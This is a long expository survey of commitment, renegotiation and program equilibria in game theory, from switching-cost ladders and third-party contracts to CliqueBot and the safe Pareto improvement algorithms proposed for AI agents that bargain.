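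As the cost of changing an announcement rises, the announcement gradually becomes a commitment. At any moment, a player is committed only against changes that would gain them less than the cost of making them. Caruana and Einav call this a commitment ladder, since players lose their reasons to change one at a time.

Their example is a firm deciding whether to enter a market and an incumbent deciding whether to fight it. The incumbent's payoff comes first.

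| | Entrant enters | Entrant stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent fights | 2, −10 | 10, 0 |
| Incumbent does not fight | 5, 3 | 12, 0 |

If each firm made one irrevocable choice, the result would depend on which firm chose first. If the entrant chose first, it would enter and the incumbent would tolerate it. If the incumbent chose first, it would choose to fight and the entrant would stay out.

Now suppose that a change at time t reduces the payoff of whoever makes it by t. Working backwards, nobody changes anything after time 10, because no change gains more than 10. Between times 5 and 10, an entrant facing a fight would still make a change to leave, because leaving avoids a loss of 10. Just before time 5, an incumbent facing entry would therefore give up nearly 5 to start a fight, because driving the entrant out raises its payoff from 5 to 10. The entrant foresees this and never enters,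 so the incumbent gets 12 without having to fight, which is more than it would get by moving first in the simpler game.

This threat would survive renegotiation. Once the incumbent has started to fight, it expects the entrant to leave, which gives the incumbent 10. Any deal that let the entrant stay would give the incumbent at most 5.

Caruana and Einav prove that in almost every game with two players and finitely many actions, the outcome does not depend on who moves when, provided both can move often enough. With three or more players, the order can matter. Players may also deliberately delay a change. In another of their examples, one player holds a bad action until the other would lose more than it gained by responding, and then switches to a better one. The switch subtracts 7 from the first player's payoff and leaves it with 6, compared with 1 from choosing the better action at the start.

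Caruana and Einav mention the prisoner's dilemma only in passing, but backward induction shows that players with the same switching costs cooperate if each would lose more by being exploited than they would gain by cheating. Suppose cooperating against a defector brings −3 instead of −1. A player gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator, so cheating can be worthwhile only while a change costs less than 1. The victim gains 3 by defecting in return, so responding is worthwhile until the cost reaches 3. Anyone who cheats while it is worthwhile leaves the victim time to respond, so both players cooperate from the start.

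With the original payoffs, cheating and responding are both worth exactly 1, so both stop being worthwhile at the same moment. The player with the last turn before that moment can defect without the other responding. Every outcome except mutual defection gives some player a reason to change, so both defect from the beginning.

Forgiveness does not undermine the threat in the −3 version. Suppose player 2 defects when changing its program lowers its payoff by 0.9, then goes back to cooperating before player 1 responds, which lowers its payoff by nearly the same amount again. Player 2 ends up with about 0.2 instead of 2, because both losses remain even if player 1 forgives everything.

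### The last player to revise

The rest of this comparison is an original derivation. Suppose changes are free again and player 2 has the last chance to revise. Suppose also that player 1's choice can no longer change and that, when the players use programs, each program reads the other's final code.

| What player 1 has fixed | Player 2's best reply | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
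| The action "cooperate" | Defect | −1 | 3 |
| The action "defect" | Defect | 0 | 0 |
| CliqueBot | Keep or submit CliqueBot | 2 | 2 |
| A program that always defects | Any program that defects against it | 0 | 0 |

When players choose plain actions, player 2 defects whether player 1 cooperates or defects, so player 1 defects too. But if they choose programs, player 2 cannot exploit CliqueBot by waiting, because any edit to a matching copy lowers player 2's payoff from 2 to at most 0.

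CliqueBot commits player 1 to a response that depends on player 2, whereas a fixed action commits player 1 to the same move whatever player 2 does. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues show in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* that players in a two-player game who voluntarily make such conditional commitments can reach any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what that player can secure alone.

Repeated chances to revise can get players out of mutual defection even if both begin with programs that always defect. Suppose they can choose only between such a program and CliqueBot, and revise at separate, random moments. Player 1 loses nothing by submitting CliqueBot, since both programs get 0 against a defector. If player 2 later gets a chance to revise, she gains 2 by submitting CliqueBot as well. The players don't need to negotiate, but both need a chance to revise before the deadline. This fits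 a general result in Kamada's thesis that when two players revise separately and one outcome is best for both, that outcome is the only equilibrium outcome.

With a wider choice of programs, the players may disagree about the terms. Player 1 could fix a program that offers player 2 a payoff of only 1, keeps 7/3 for player 1, and defects against any program that does not accept. Player 2, who revises last, would do best to accept. Revising last can therefore be a disadvantage with programs, although it is an advantage with plain actions.

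If player 1's program accepts only terms that give each player 2, and player 2's accepts only terms that give 1 to player 1 and 7/3 to player 2, both get 0 until one player accepts the other's terms. Calcagno, Lovo and colleagues (2013) study games in which the players prefer different equilibria and revise at separate, random moments. Except in borderline cases, only one equilibrium remains possible, and which one depends on the payoffs and on how often each player can revise.

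Rising costs of changing code favour the equal terms in this dispute. Player 1 would gain 1 by giving way, and player 2 would gain 2. If changes cost both players the same, player 1 stops being willing to give way once a change costs more than 1, while player 2 remains willing until it costs 2. Player 2 foresees this and submits the equal terms from the start. The result reverses if changes cost player 2 more than twice as much as they cost player 1, so each player has a reason to make their own code costly to change before the other does.

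## When one side rewrites its own program

Another way to make code hard to change is to give someone else a say over it. Economists have studied a similar arrangement since Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A player signs a contract with a third party, who either plays on the player's behalf or collects a payment if the player backs down. But the player and the third party can rewrite the contract without the opponent's agreement whenever both gain.

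One side rewriting its own program is a different danger from renegotiation between the two players. CliqueBot's owner would drop the program's threat only as part of a joint deal. A program's threat to flood the market when a rival firm cheats is less secure, because an owner who could edit the program after seeing the rival's move would cut output without needing the rival's agreement.

### Contracts as commitments

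*Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts under Asymmetric Information*, by Gerratana and Koçkesen, compares different kinds of contract in an entry game. A firm decides whether to enter a market. If it enters, the incumbent either fights with low prices or shares the market. The incumbent's costs may be low or high, and the entrant does not know which. The numbers below are invented to fit the paper's conditions, and the entrant's payoff comes first.

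| | Incumbent fights | Incumbent shares |
|---|---|---|
| Low costs | −1, 6 | 2, 7 |
| High costs | −1, 0 | 2, 5 |

If the entrant stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 10. Once the entrant is in, the incumbent does better by sharing, whatever its costs, so without a contract the entrant comes in.

Now suppose the incumbent first signs a contract to pay a bank 6 if it ever shares the market. Sharing would then leave it with 1 or −1, so it would rather fight and get 6 or 0. If the entrant can read the contract and nobody can change it, the entrant stays out, and the incumbent gets its 10 without ever paying the bank. Managers' pay, loans and trade policy can all work this way. The equivalent in a program game is code that the opponent can read and the owner cannot edit.

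Secrecy weakens such contracts. Michael Katz showed in 1991 that if players delegate a game under contracts their opponents cannot see, the Nash equilibrium outcomes are the same as without delegation. As with secretly replaced code, a player can change the contract without affecting what the opponent does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome in the prisoner's dilemma.

Secret contracts can still matter when one player moves first. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) showed that these contracts can support every Nash equilibrium outcome of such a game, including outcomes that rest on threats the player would not otherwise carry out. The entrant may stay out because it expects the incumbent to have signed a contract, and an incumbent that expects no entry loses nothing by signing one. But the entrant may also expect no contract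 and enter, and an incumbent that foresees this has no reason to sign.

### Rewriting the contract after entry

Suppose the contract is public but the incumbent and the bank can change it. The firm enters, and the incumbent and the bank both know that the incumbent's costs are low. Fighting would give the incumbent 6 and the bank nothing. If they replace the contract with a flat payment of 0.5 to the bank, the incumbent can share the market and keep 6.5. Both gain, so they drop the threat to fight, and the entrant can foresee this.

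Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, explain why this happens in general. A contract changes the outcome by committing the player to a bad response in a situation the players do not expect to reach. If they do reach it, the player and the third party can switch to a better response and share the gain. When both are fully informed and can renegotiate freely, the only outcomes that survive are those that are subgame-perfect without any contract.

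Private information can prevent the rewrite. In Dewatripont (1988), *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, an incumbent firm signs a contract with its workers to deter a rival. The contract does not deter the rival if the firm and the workers have the same information. But if one side knows something the other doesn't, an agreement to produce too much after entry can survive renegotiation and keep the rival out.

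Hidden information alone does not protect the bank contract from renegotiation, however. Under that contract, the incumbent fights whether its costs are low or high, so the bank expects to receive nothing in either case. It will accept a flat 0.5 without needing to know the costs. In these models, any threat to respond identically in every case fails for the same reason, unless the player would respond that way anyway.

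A threat with an exception can survive. Suppose the incumbent owes the bank 4, instead of 6, for sharing. If its costs are low, it fights, since it gets 6 from fighting and 3 from sharing. If its costs are high, it shares, since it gets 1 from sharing and 0 from fighting. If the chance of low costs is 70%, the entrant's expected payoff from entering is 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 2 = −0.1, so it stays out. Entry is unprofitable whenever that chance is above 2/3.

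After entry, a low-cost incumbent would still like to share the market, but it gains only 1 by doing so, so it will offer the bank less than 1 for permission. A high-cost incumbent would make the same offer to avoid paying 4. The bank cannot tell them apart, so it refuses, because it expects 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 from the existing contract.

The bank's beliefs matter more if low costs are very likely. If the probability of low costs is 90%, the existing contract is worth only 0.4 to the bank, so the bank would refuse an offer of 0.9 only if it took the offer as a sign of high costs. Gerratana and Koçkesen still count the contract as renegotiation-proof, because their definition requires only that some belief would justify refusing.

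To state the definition, let θ be what only the player knows, b(θ) what the player does under the existing contract, and f(θ) what the player then pays the third party. Let b′(θ) and g(θ) be the corresponding action and payment under a replacement, where b′ must be something the player would choose to do under it. The player wants the replacement in case θ if

u(b′(θ), θ) − g(θ) > u(b(θ), θ) − f(θ).

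The existing contract is renegotiation-proof if, for every replacement that the player wants in some case, there is a case θ′ where

f(θ′) ≥ g(θ′).

The third party must always have some reason to fear that it would lose by agreeing. For contracts the opponent cannot see, Gerratana and Koçkesen prove that a plan of play survives exactly when it meets this condition, is a Nash equilibrium of the game without contracts, and respects the player's incentives. In the entry game, the incumbent gains more from sharing when its costs are high, so no contract can make it share when its costs are low and fight when they are high.

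The threat therefore has to make an exception for the case in which the player most wants to back down. Gerratana and Koçkesen draw the same lesson for central banks and budgets. For example, a credible inflation target has to allow higher inflation when unemployment is high.

### When the third party cannot see the opponent's move

The hidden fact can also be what the opponent did. Suppose a proposer must offer a responder either 1 or 3 out of a total of 4, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. The responder would normally accept 1. But if a third party has agreed to pay her 2 whenever she refuses, she turns down 1 and accepts 3, so the proposer offers 3.

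If the proposer offers 1 anyway, the responder could ask the third party for a flat payment of 1.5 instead. She would then accept the offer and get 2.5 in total, and the third party would save 0.5. But the third party cannot see what the proposer offered. If the offer was 3, the third party owes nothing under the old contract, and the responder would be asking for 1.5 to accept an offer she was going to accept anyway. The third party can therefore reasonably refuse.

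Gerratana and Koçkesen find that in a bargaining game of this kind, such contracts can support every possible offer. They can also help a firm that chooses its output second. Under standard assumptions, there is an equilibrium where the first firm produces only what it would if both chose at once, which is less than moving first would normally allow.

The third party must remain unable to verify the opponent's move even after the game. Otherwise, the new contract could make payment depend on the true offer, and the threat would fail.

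Renegotiation can also face obstacles unrelated to information. Bensaid and Gary-Bobo showed in 1993 that contracts can keep some of their commitment power when payoffs cannot be freely transferred between the player and the third party. Polo and Tedeschi find in *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games* that renegotiation and secrecy have similar effects only in particular cases, so a result about hidden code does not automatically apply to editable code.

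### When renegotiation helps the players collude

The chance to renegotiate can also add equilibria. Merzoni (2008), in *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate*, studies two firms whose owners hire managers to choose output and pay them based on a mix of profit and revenue. Putting more weight on revenue makes a manager produce more, which pushes the rival to produce less. When both owners do this, total output rises and both earn less profit.

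Suppose the highest price any buyer would pay is 2 above the full cost of a unit, and each unit sold lowers the price by 1. With public, fixed contracts, each firm produces 0.8 and earns 0.32. Owners who chose output themselves would each produce about 0.67 and earn 0.44. They would earn the most together by producing 0.5 each, which would earn each of them 0.5.

Merzoni then adds one round of renegotiation before the managers choose output, after which everyone sees the final contracts. The owners can now start with contracts that give each manager just enough to stay if both firms hold output down. If one owner switches to a more aggressive contract, the other firm's manager expects lower pay and threatens to quit unless that firm renegotiates. This reopens both contracts, and each firm ends up earning 0.32. This deters the switch, so the owners can sustain any equal output from 0.5 to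 0.8 per firm.

Both owners would rather return to 0.5 than settle for 0.32, so they have a reason to renegotiate the deterrent. The model prevents this by allowing only one round. With another round, they might restore the original contracts, and the owner who switched would have lost nothing, as in a revision window.

In 2006, Katz described a more direct route to cooperation. If each firm's contract can depend on the other's, each manager can punish a rival whose contract does not support the joint plan. This is close to a program equilibrium, but it uses contracts instead of code.

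### Hiding a coin toss from the other party

A contract can create private information that did not exist beforehand. *Self-Revealing Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, uses such information to stop renegotiation between an employer and a worker. The parties cannot simply ban renegotiation, because courts generally refuse to enforce clauses that forbid later changes.

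The starting point is a 1990 model by Fudenberg and Tirole in which an employer cannot see how hard a worker works. To motivate her, he must pay more when output is good. But once she has done the work, both would prefer a fixed wage, because she dislikes risk and he does not mind it. If she expects him to offer one, she has no reason to work hard. Fudenberg and Tirole found that the employer then cannot ensure that she works hard.

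For example, let the worker's utility be the square root of her wage, minus 2 if she works hard. Output is good with probability 3/4 if she does and 1/4 if she doesn't. Suppose she needs a utility of 5 to take the job. The cheapest contract that motivates her pays 64 for good output and 16 for bad, at an expected cost of 52. After she has worked hard, a fixed wage of 49 would give her the same utility and save the employer 3.

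Attar and colleagues add a private lottery to the contract. When the employer proposes new terms, the worker can secretly ask for a coin toss before she answers. The coin toss makes her existing contract better or worse, and only she sees the result.

| Worker's existing contract | Wage if output is good | Wage if output is bad | Her utility | Expected cost to employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She does not ask for the toss | 64 | 16 | 5 | 52 |
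| She asks and loses | 36 | 4 | 3 | 28 |
| She asks and wins | 100 | 36 | 7 | 84 |

The employer now has no profitable offer. A fixed wage just above 25 attracts her only if she has lost the toss. If she has won, she keeps the old contract, and he pays 84 on average. His expected cost is therefore about (25 + 84)/2 = 54.5, more than the 52 he would pay by leaving the contract alone. For her to accept even after winning, he would have to offer more than 81, which is also above 52.

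He must not see her request or the result of the coin toss while he can still renegotiate. Suppose he could see the coin and offered a fixed wage just above 49 only when it landed on her winning side. She would then do better not to ask for the toss, and his expected cost would fall to about (49 + 52)/2 = 50.5.

The contract reveals her request and the result only when it pays out, so that a court can check the wages. If she accepts the new terms, the contract never reveals either. A slight adjustment to the wages makes hard work without renegotiation the only equilibrium outcome.

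Existing smart contracts, which are programs that run on a public blockchain, cannot send her a private result. Attar and colleagues therefore make the coin public and let her secretly choose which side wins. She posts a cryptographic code that fixes her choice without revealing it, and discloses the choice when the contract pays out. Until then, the employer can read the contract and see the coin but doesn't know whether she has won. Attar and colleagues provide a working program for this.

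He cannot avoid the lottery by demanding an immediate answer, because the original contract gives her the right to use it and he cannot remove that right without her consent. An earlier version, *Mediated Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2025), relied instead on the legal doctrine of duress, which protects a person's chance to seek advice before signing.

The lottery works however many offers the employer makes, provided each new contract replaces the old one. If he can instead add to the old contract, he can defeat the simple version by offering to top up her pay only if that contract pays exactly 64 or 16. She would then skip the toss and accept. Attar and colleagues propose a modified contract in which her pay after bad output doesn't depend on what she reported, and state that this restores the result for a common class of preferences.

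The method also depends on the worker's dislike of risk, which makes the lottery expensive for the employer. A bank that cares only about its average profit would be easier to buy out. Suppose dropping a threat is worth G to its owner, and the bank can secretly toss a coin to decide whether it wins D from the owner or loses D to the owner. The owner can offer terms that the bank accepts only after losing the toss. The owner then gains about G + D half the time and loses D the other half, so it gains about G/2 on average. This lottery would therefore not stop the owner from trying to withdraw the threat.

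### What stands in for the program's consent

The comparison with programs fails because a program has no interests and cannot refuse an edit, whereas a bank can refuse to release an incumbent from its contract and Merzoni's managers can threaten to quit. If a program's owner can change it freely after the opponent has moved, its threats are only as credible as the owner's willingness to carry them out.

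Someone else must therefore be able to block the edit and have a reason to do so. This could be a bank that receives a deposit from the program if the program backs down, or a person who holds a second key. A key holder who loses nothing from the edit will probably agree to it for a small fee, just as the bank agreed to drop the threat to fight in every case.

Dividing control among several parties may help keep a commitment credible. Corts and Neher (2003), in *Credible Delegation*, find that delegation can remain a credible commitment when contracts are secret or renegotiable, but only if a player delegates to several firms with separate owners. Before accepting its contract, each firm then has to consider how the player might renegotiate with the others.

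Fully readable code lets the opponent see the threat, but it can also remove what keeps the owner from withdrawing it. In the entry game, the threat survives because the bank does not know the incumbent's costs. If the bank could read them in the incumbent's program, it would accept 0.5 from a low-cost incumbent and let it share the market. The entrant would foresee this and enter.

The entrant needs to know only the rule the program follows, the payment to the bank and the chance that costs are low, not the costs themselves. An incumbent could publish the code and keep the cost figure as a private input. A low-cost incumbent would have no reason to enter a false figure, since the program would then share the market and pay the bank 4, leaving the incumbent with 3 instead of 6.

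DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, show that programs can also be written to disclose private information only if the other player's program meets certain conditions. In some cases this makes full cooperation possible where unconditional disclosure does not. The paper does not study renegotiation, but such a program could in principle show an opponent the information it needs while hiding it from whoever must approve an edit. That works only if the opponent has no reason to pass it on. An entrant that learned the incumbent's costs were low would want to tell the bank, because the bank would then agree to drop the threat.

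## Programs that respond to revisions or renegotiate by rule

Players can decide, before anyone deviates, how their programs will respond to changes in code, rather than making the code hard to change. A program might automatically drop a punishment if the other player restores their code, or follow a general rule for moving to better terms whenever the two programs would otherwise produce a bad outcome.

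### Clauses that respond to the other player's edits

CliqueBot reads only the final version of the other player's code, so it cooperates with a player who breaks the agreement in a draft but restores the agreed code in time. If programs could also read earlier drafts, player 1 could submit a program that defects against anyone who broke the agreement in any draft. This rule would deter player 2 from doing so. But if player 2 broke the agreement anyway and then restored the code, the rule would leave both players with a payoff of 0, and player 1 would do better to delete it.

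Player 1 could instead make forgiveness conditional on a penalty like the one for reopening an agreement in a revision window. Player 1 would then get 2.1 and have no reason to delete the clause.

Clauses that make concessions are harder to get right. Suppose two players are dividing 100, and each asks for 40 or 60. Each gets what they ask for, unless both ask for 60, when both get nothing.

| | Player 2 asks for 40 | Player 2 asks for 60 |
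|---|---|---|
| Player 1 asks for 40 | 40, 40 | 40, 60 |
| Player 1 asks for 60 | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

A player who asks for 40 always gets 40. If the other player asks for 60 with probability q, a player who asks for 60 gets 60(1 − q) on average, which is more than 40 only if q is below 1/3.

Now suppose player 1 submits a yielding program, which asks for 60 unless the other program will ask for 60 no matter what, in which case it asks for 40. This seems better than always asking for 40, because it never brings less and it brings 60 against anyone who asks for 40. But if player 2 expects player 1 to submit a yielding program, player 2 gains by submitting a fixed demand for 60. Player 1 can foresee this and may prefer a fixed demand too. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, makes this point in a footnote to its 2026 research agenda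 and concludes that two AI systems might stick to incompatible demands even if both can make conditional ones.

The yielding clause leaves the players with the same problem as before. Suppose a yielding program gets 40 against either a copy of itself or a fixed demand. A fixed demand gets 60 against a yielding program and 0 against another fixed demand. These are the payoffs of the original game, with "yield" in place of "ask for 40", so a fixed demand is again the better choice if the chance of meeting another one is below 1/3. A clause that yields only to certain fixed demands would encourage players to submit those demands.

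A reader who commented on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda* argued that capable agents would solve this with a policy that doesn't reward threats. In the demand game, for example, player 1's program could give way to a fixed demand of 60 only 65% of the time. Player 2 would then get an average of 0.65 × 60 = 39 from that demand, less than the 40 from asking for 40, and player 1 would still get 26 on average. Anthony DiGiovanni, who wrote the agenda, replied that such a policy deters only a player who expects it. Player 2 may have committed to 60 believing that player 1 would use some other policy.

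### Renegotiation programs

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) keep the players' demands the same but change what happens when those demands conflict. They build on the idea of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how the players act that makes no player worse off, whatever the players would otherwise have done.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduced this idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, where players have representatives play a game for them and can jointly change the representatives' instructions. For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could tell their representatives to hold a lottery instead, which would give each country the same chance of getting the territory as a war would, without the fighting.

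DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate their version with a scheduling game. Two people have AI assistants arrange a meeting, and the people meet only if both assistants choose the same slot.

| | Player 2: slot 1 | Player 2: slot 2 | Player 2: slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The players are in a subjective equilibrium if each submits the program that seems best given their beliefs about the other's program, even if those beliefs are wrong. Suppose player 1 thinks player 2's program will probably accept a fixed demand for slot 1 and will otherwise insist on slot 2. A fixed demand for slot 1 yields 3 if player 2's program accepts it and 0 if not, while accepting slot 2 yields 1 for certain. Player 1 therefore prefers the fixed demand if they put the probability of acceptance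 above 1/3. If player 2 reasons the same way about slot 2, their fixed demands clash and both get 0.

A renegotiation program could rescue them. It has two parts: a default program, which is whatever the player would otherwise have submitted, and a renegotiation function, which replaces some outcomes with others that are at least as good for both players. The program, which DiGiovanni and colleagues call Algorithm 1, works as follows:

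1. Check whether the other program is also a renegotiation program.
2. If it is, work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. Apply both players' renegotiation functions to that outcome.
4. If the two functions give the same result, play this player's part in it.
5. If they give different results, play this player's part in the default outcome.
6. If the other program is not a renegotiation program, run the default program against it.

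In the scheduling game, both players could use a function that replaces any clash with slot 3. Their default programs would still output slots 1 and 2, but each player would get a payoff of 1 instead of 0.

Proposition 1 states that if both players add the same renegotiation function to their programs, the change is a safe Pareto improvement. The result follows directly from the definitions, but it does not show that either player would choose to add the function. A player might worry that being willing to renegotiate would weaken their bargaining position.

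Proposition 2 addresses this worry by comparing a program with the same program plus a renegotiation function. If the other program does not renegotiate, or its function gives a different result, the default outcome stands. If the two functions agree, the player does at least as well as under the default outcome. Adding the function therefore never leaves the player worse off, and DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that indifferent players will add it.

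The argument also assumes that nobody punishes a program for containing a renegotiation function. When two programs fail to renegotiate, each must respond to the other as it would to the other's default program. DiGiovanni and colleagues think it implausible that players would treat a renegotiation program differently from its default in this case, since the two behave the same when renegotiation fails.

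CliqueBot violates this assumption because it compares the programs' text. If both players submit a plain CliqueBot, player 1 gets 2, but if player 1 adds a renegotiation function, player 2's CliqueBot will defect. A program designed to punish anyone who proposes renegotiation would also defect.

### Automatic forgiveness in the prisoner's dilemma

Algorithm 1 can also cancel a punishment clause. The application that follows is original.

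Suppose both players agree to use CliqueBot as their default, plus a rule that replaces mutual defection with mutual cooperation and leaves every other outcome unchanged. Suppose also that player 1's program defects against any program without this rule. The table shows the outcomes if player 1 keeps to the agreement, with player 1's payoff first.

| What player 2 submits | Payoffs without renegotiation | Final payoffs |
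|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot, with the rule | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| CliqueBot plus a harmless comment, with the rule | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| A program that always defects, with the rule | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| A program that always cooperates, with the rule | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| A program that always defects, without the rule | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Player 2 loses nothing by making defection the default, but no choice gives player 2 a payoff above 2. Mutual cooperation is therefore still an equilibrium, though not a strict one. The punishment clause no longer gives player 2 a reason to keep the agreed default, only a reason to include the rule. One advantage is that the players no longer punish each other for harmless edits.

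The rule also prevents player 2 from using a deviation to bargain for better terms. In a revision window, player 2 could ask for as much as 8/3. Under the rule, a renegotiation function that gave player 2 more than 2 would not match player 1's, so both players would get 0.

Player 1's program must defect against code without the rule, and Algorithm 1 does not ensure this. Suppose player 1's default is an ordinary CliqueBot, and player 2 submits an ordinary CliqueBot without the rule. Player 1's program runs its default, which cooperates because player 2's program is a CliqueBot. Player 2's program defects because player 1's program contains extra code, so player 2 gets 3 and player 1 gets −1. The players can avoid this by choosing defaults that always defect. Two programs with the rule and these defaults still cooperate, because the rule replaces their mutual defection.

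A penalty for changing the agreed default would give player 2 a stronger reason to keep it. Algorithm 1 cannot impose one, because its renegotiation function depends only on the default outcome, and mutual defection is the same outcome whichever player caused it. If the function could also read the default programs, it could impose the revision-window penalty on whichever player changed the default, leaving that player with 1.7 instead of 2.

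### When the players propose different improvements

Algorithm 1 works only if both renegotiation functions give the same result. In the scheduling game, player 1 might propose slot 1 after a clash while player 2 proposes slot 2, and both would still get 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer recognised this as a general difficulty with safe Pareto improvements, because the players may bargain over which improvement to use.

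DiGiovanni and colleagues' partial solution, Algorithm 2, lets each program accept a set of outcomes. If the two programs' sets overlap, a selection function picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. An outcome is efficient if no alternative would make one player better off without making the other worse off. If the sets don't overlap, the default outcome stands.

The players must use the same selection function, but they have no reason to bargain over it, because a player who dislikes one function can get the same result as under another by changing which outcomes their program accepts. DiGiovanni and colleagues compare agreeing on a selection function to agreeing on a programming language.

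The players can be sure of getting the Pareto meet minimum this way, which gives each player the lowest payoff that player receives in any efficient outcome. In the scheduling game, meeting in slot 1 and meeting in slot 2 are both efficient, and the less favoured player gets 1 in each. The Pareto meet minimum is therefore 1 for each player, the same as each gets by meeting in slot 3.

In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé and colleagues explain the idea with two countries that can either divide a territory worth 100 or fight a war that costs each of them 50. The worst efficient outcome for a country is to concede the whole territory and get 0. Suppose each country keeps its bargaining strategy but agrees to replace war with an outcome worth 0 to both. The replacement matters only if they fail to reach a deal, in which case both avoid the war.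 Neither country then does worse than if it had conceded the whole territory.

Programs can reach this minimum without agreeing beforehand on a particular improvement. Suppose two programs would clash in the scheduling game, leaving both players with 0. Player 1 adds to the acceptable set every outcome that is worth exactly 1 to player 2 and at least 1 to player 1. Player 2 adds every outcome worth exactly 1 to player 1 and at least 1 to player 2. The only outcome both players add is the one worth 1 to each.

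In general, each player adds outcomes that raise the other's payoff to the minimum but no further. If the other player would already get more than the minimum, the added outcomes leave that payoff unchanged. Theorem 3 applies to any subjective equilibrium that gives some player less than the minimum. If both players extend their programs in this way, the new programs are also a subjective equilibrium under the same beliefs, and each player gets at least the minimum.

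The outcomes a program accepts must depend on the other program. Suppose player 1's program would otherwise reach a deal worth 2 to player 1 and 0.5 to player 2. If it also accepted an outcome worth 1 to each player, whatever the other program was, the selection function might choose that outcome, and player 1 would get 1 instead of 2. Player 1 should therefore add that outcome only against programs with which it would otherwise get less than 1.

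Theorem 3 needs three main assumptions. The first is that nobody punishes a program for using Algorithm 2. The second is that if the players add outcomes that are at least as good for both as the one the selection function would have picked, the function's new choice leaves neither player worse off. The third is that player 1 believes player 2 will not respond to the added outcomes by rejecting other outcomes that player 1 would like, and that player 2 believes the same of player 1.

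DiGiovanni and colleagues defend this last assumption by pointing out that player 1 has not added any outcome that is better for player 2 but worse for player 1 than what they would otherwise get. Player 2 therefore seems to gain nothing by rejecting other outcomes. If player 1 offered player 2 more than the minimum, she might reject player 1's favourite outcome to get the better offer.

The research agenda credits Lukas Finnveden with pointing out a flaw in this defence. Under Algorithm 2, player 1 offers the minimum to every program that uses the algorithm, however aggressively it renegotiates, so player 2 has less to lose by being aggressive. Suppose she can accept a coin toss between slots 1 and 2, worth 2 to each player, or hold out for slot 2, worth 3 to her. If failure would leave her with 0, she does better on average by holding out only if it succeeds more than 2/3 of the time. If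 failure would leave her with 1, it only has to succeed more than half the time.

A possible fix is to offer the minimum only to players who do not bargain harder because of the offer. The agenda describes this as apparently straightforward, but the Center on Long-Term Risk has not yet formally confirmed that it works.

Even under the original assumptions, DiGiovanni and colleagues cannot guarantee more than the minimum. Proposition 5 shows this for programs that renegotiate over many rounds and improve on the previous outcome each time. If each player expects the other to concede almost everything by the last round, each will offer only tiny improvements before then. In the scheduling game, both could end up with barely more than 1 each, although a coin toss between slots 1 and 2 would give them 2 each.

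Theorem 3 gives the players no useful guarantee in the prisoner's dilemma. If one player cooperates and the other defects, the outcome is efficient and the cooperator gets −1. The Pareto meet minimum is therefore −1 for each player, and even mutual defection gives them more. In the Cournot duopoly, a punishment that leaves both firms with no profit still gives each its minimum, because a firm that concedes the whole market also earns nothing. So the theorem does not imply that players would call off either punishment. It helps only in games where conflict is worse for some player than giving in completely.

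### How renegotiation can raise demands

In the demand game, conflict is worse for both players than giving in. The Pareto meet minimum is 40 each, because the efficient outcomes give 60 to one player and 40 to the other. Suppose both programs contain a rule that gives each player 40 when both ask for 60. Asking for 60 then brings

60(1 − q) + 40q = 60 − 20q,

where q is again the probability that the other player asks for 60. This is never less than 40, and it is more than 40 unless the other player is certain to ask for 60. If q is 1/2, for example, asking for 60 brings 30 without the rule and 50 with it. The rule therefore removes the only reason to ask for less.

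A smaller payoff after a clash weakens that reason but doesn't remove it. If the rule gives each player c after a clash, a player gains by asking for 60 when q is below 20/(60 − c). In the symmetric equilibrium of the demand game, both players ask for 60 with the same probability, and neither can gain by changing it. The table, also an original calculation, shows how this equilibrium changes with c.

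| Payoff to each after a clash | Probability that each player asks for 60 | How often they clash | Each player's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 11% | 40 |
| 20 | 1/2 | 25% | 40 |
| 30 | 2/3 | 44% | 40 |
| 40 | 1 | 100% | 40 |

As clashes become less harmful, the players clash more often, and on average they gain nothing. The rule does help players who would have asked for 60 anyway, since they get 40 after a clash instead of 0. But it can make an unequal agreement harder to keep. If the players had agreed on 60 for player 1 and 40 for player 2, player 2 could now ask for 60 at no risk, and player 1 would get only 40.

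This is consistent with Proposition 2 and Theorem 3, which show that adding renegotiation to a given program doesn't hurt the player who adds it. But the prospect of renegotiation can change which program the player starts with. Oesterheld has raised a related concern about safe Pareto improvements in general. An improvement on the players' default strategies is not necessarily better than every other strategy they could have chosen.

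### Keeping demands unchanged

The Center on Long-Term Risk compares the problem to moral hazard, in which people take more risks because insurance will cover their losses. It expects players to agree to a safe Pareto improvement only if agreeing doesn't encourage the other side to demand more. It proposes two ways to make this condition precise.

Participation independence requires a player to make the demands they would have made if the other player had not taken part in the improvement. Foreknowledge independence requires a player to make the demands they would have made if they had known beforehand that the other player would not take part.

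A player can satisfy participation independence and still ask for more because of the rule. Suppose player 1 thinks there is a 50% chance that player 2 will ask for 60 and, independently, an 80% chance that player 2's program contains the rule giving each player 40 after a clash. Asking for 60 then brings

0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 40 = 46,

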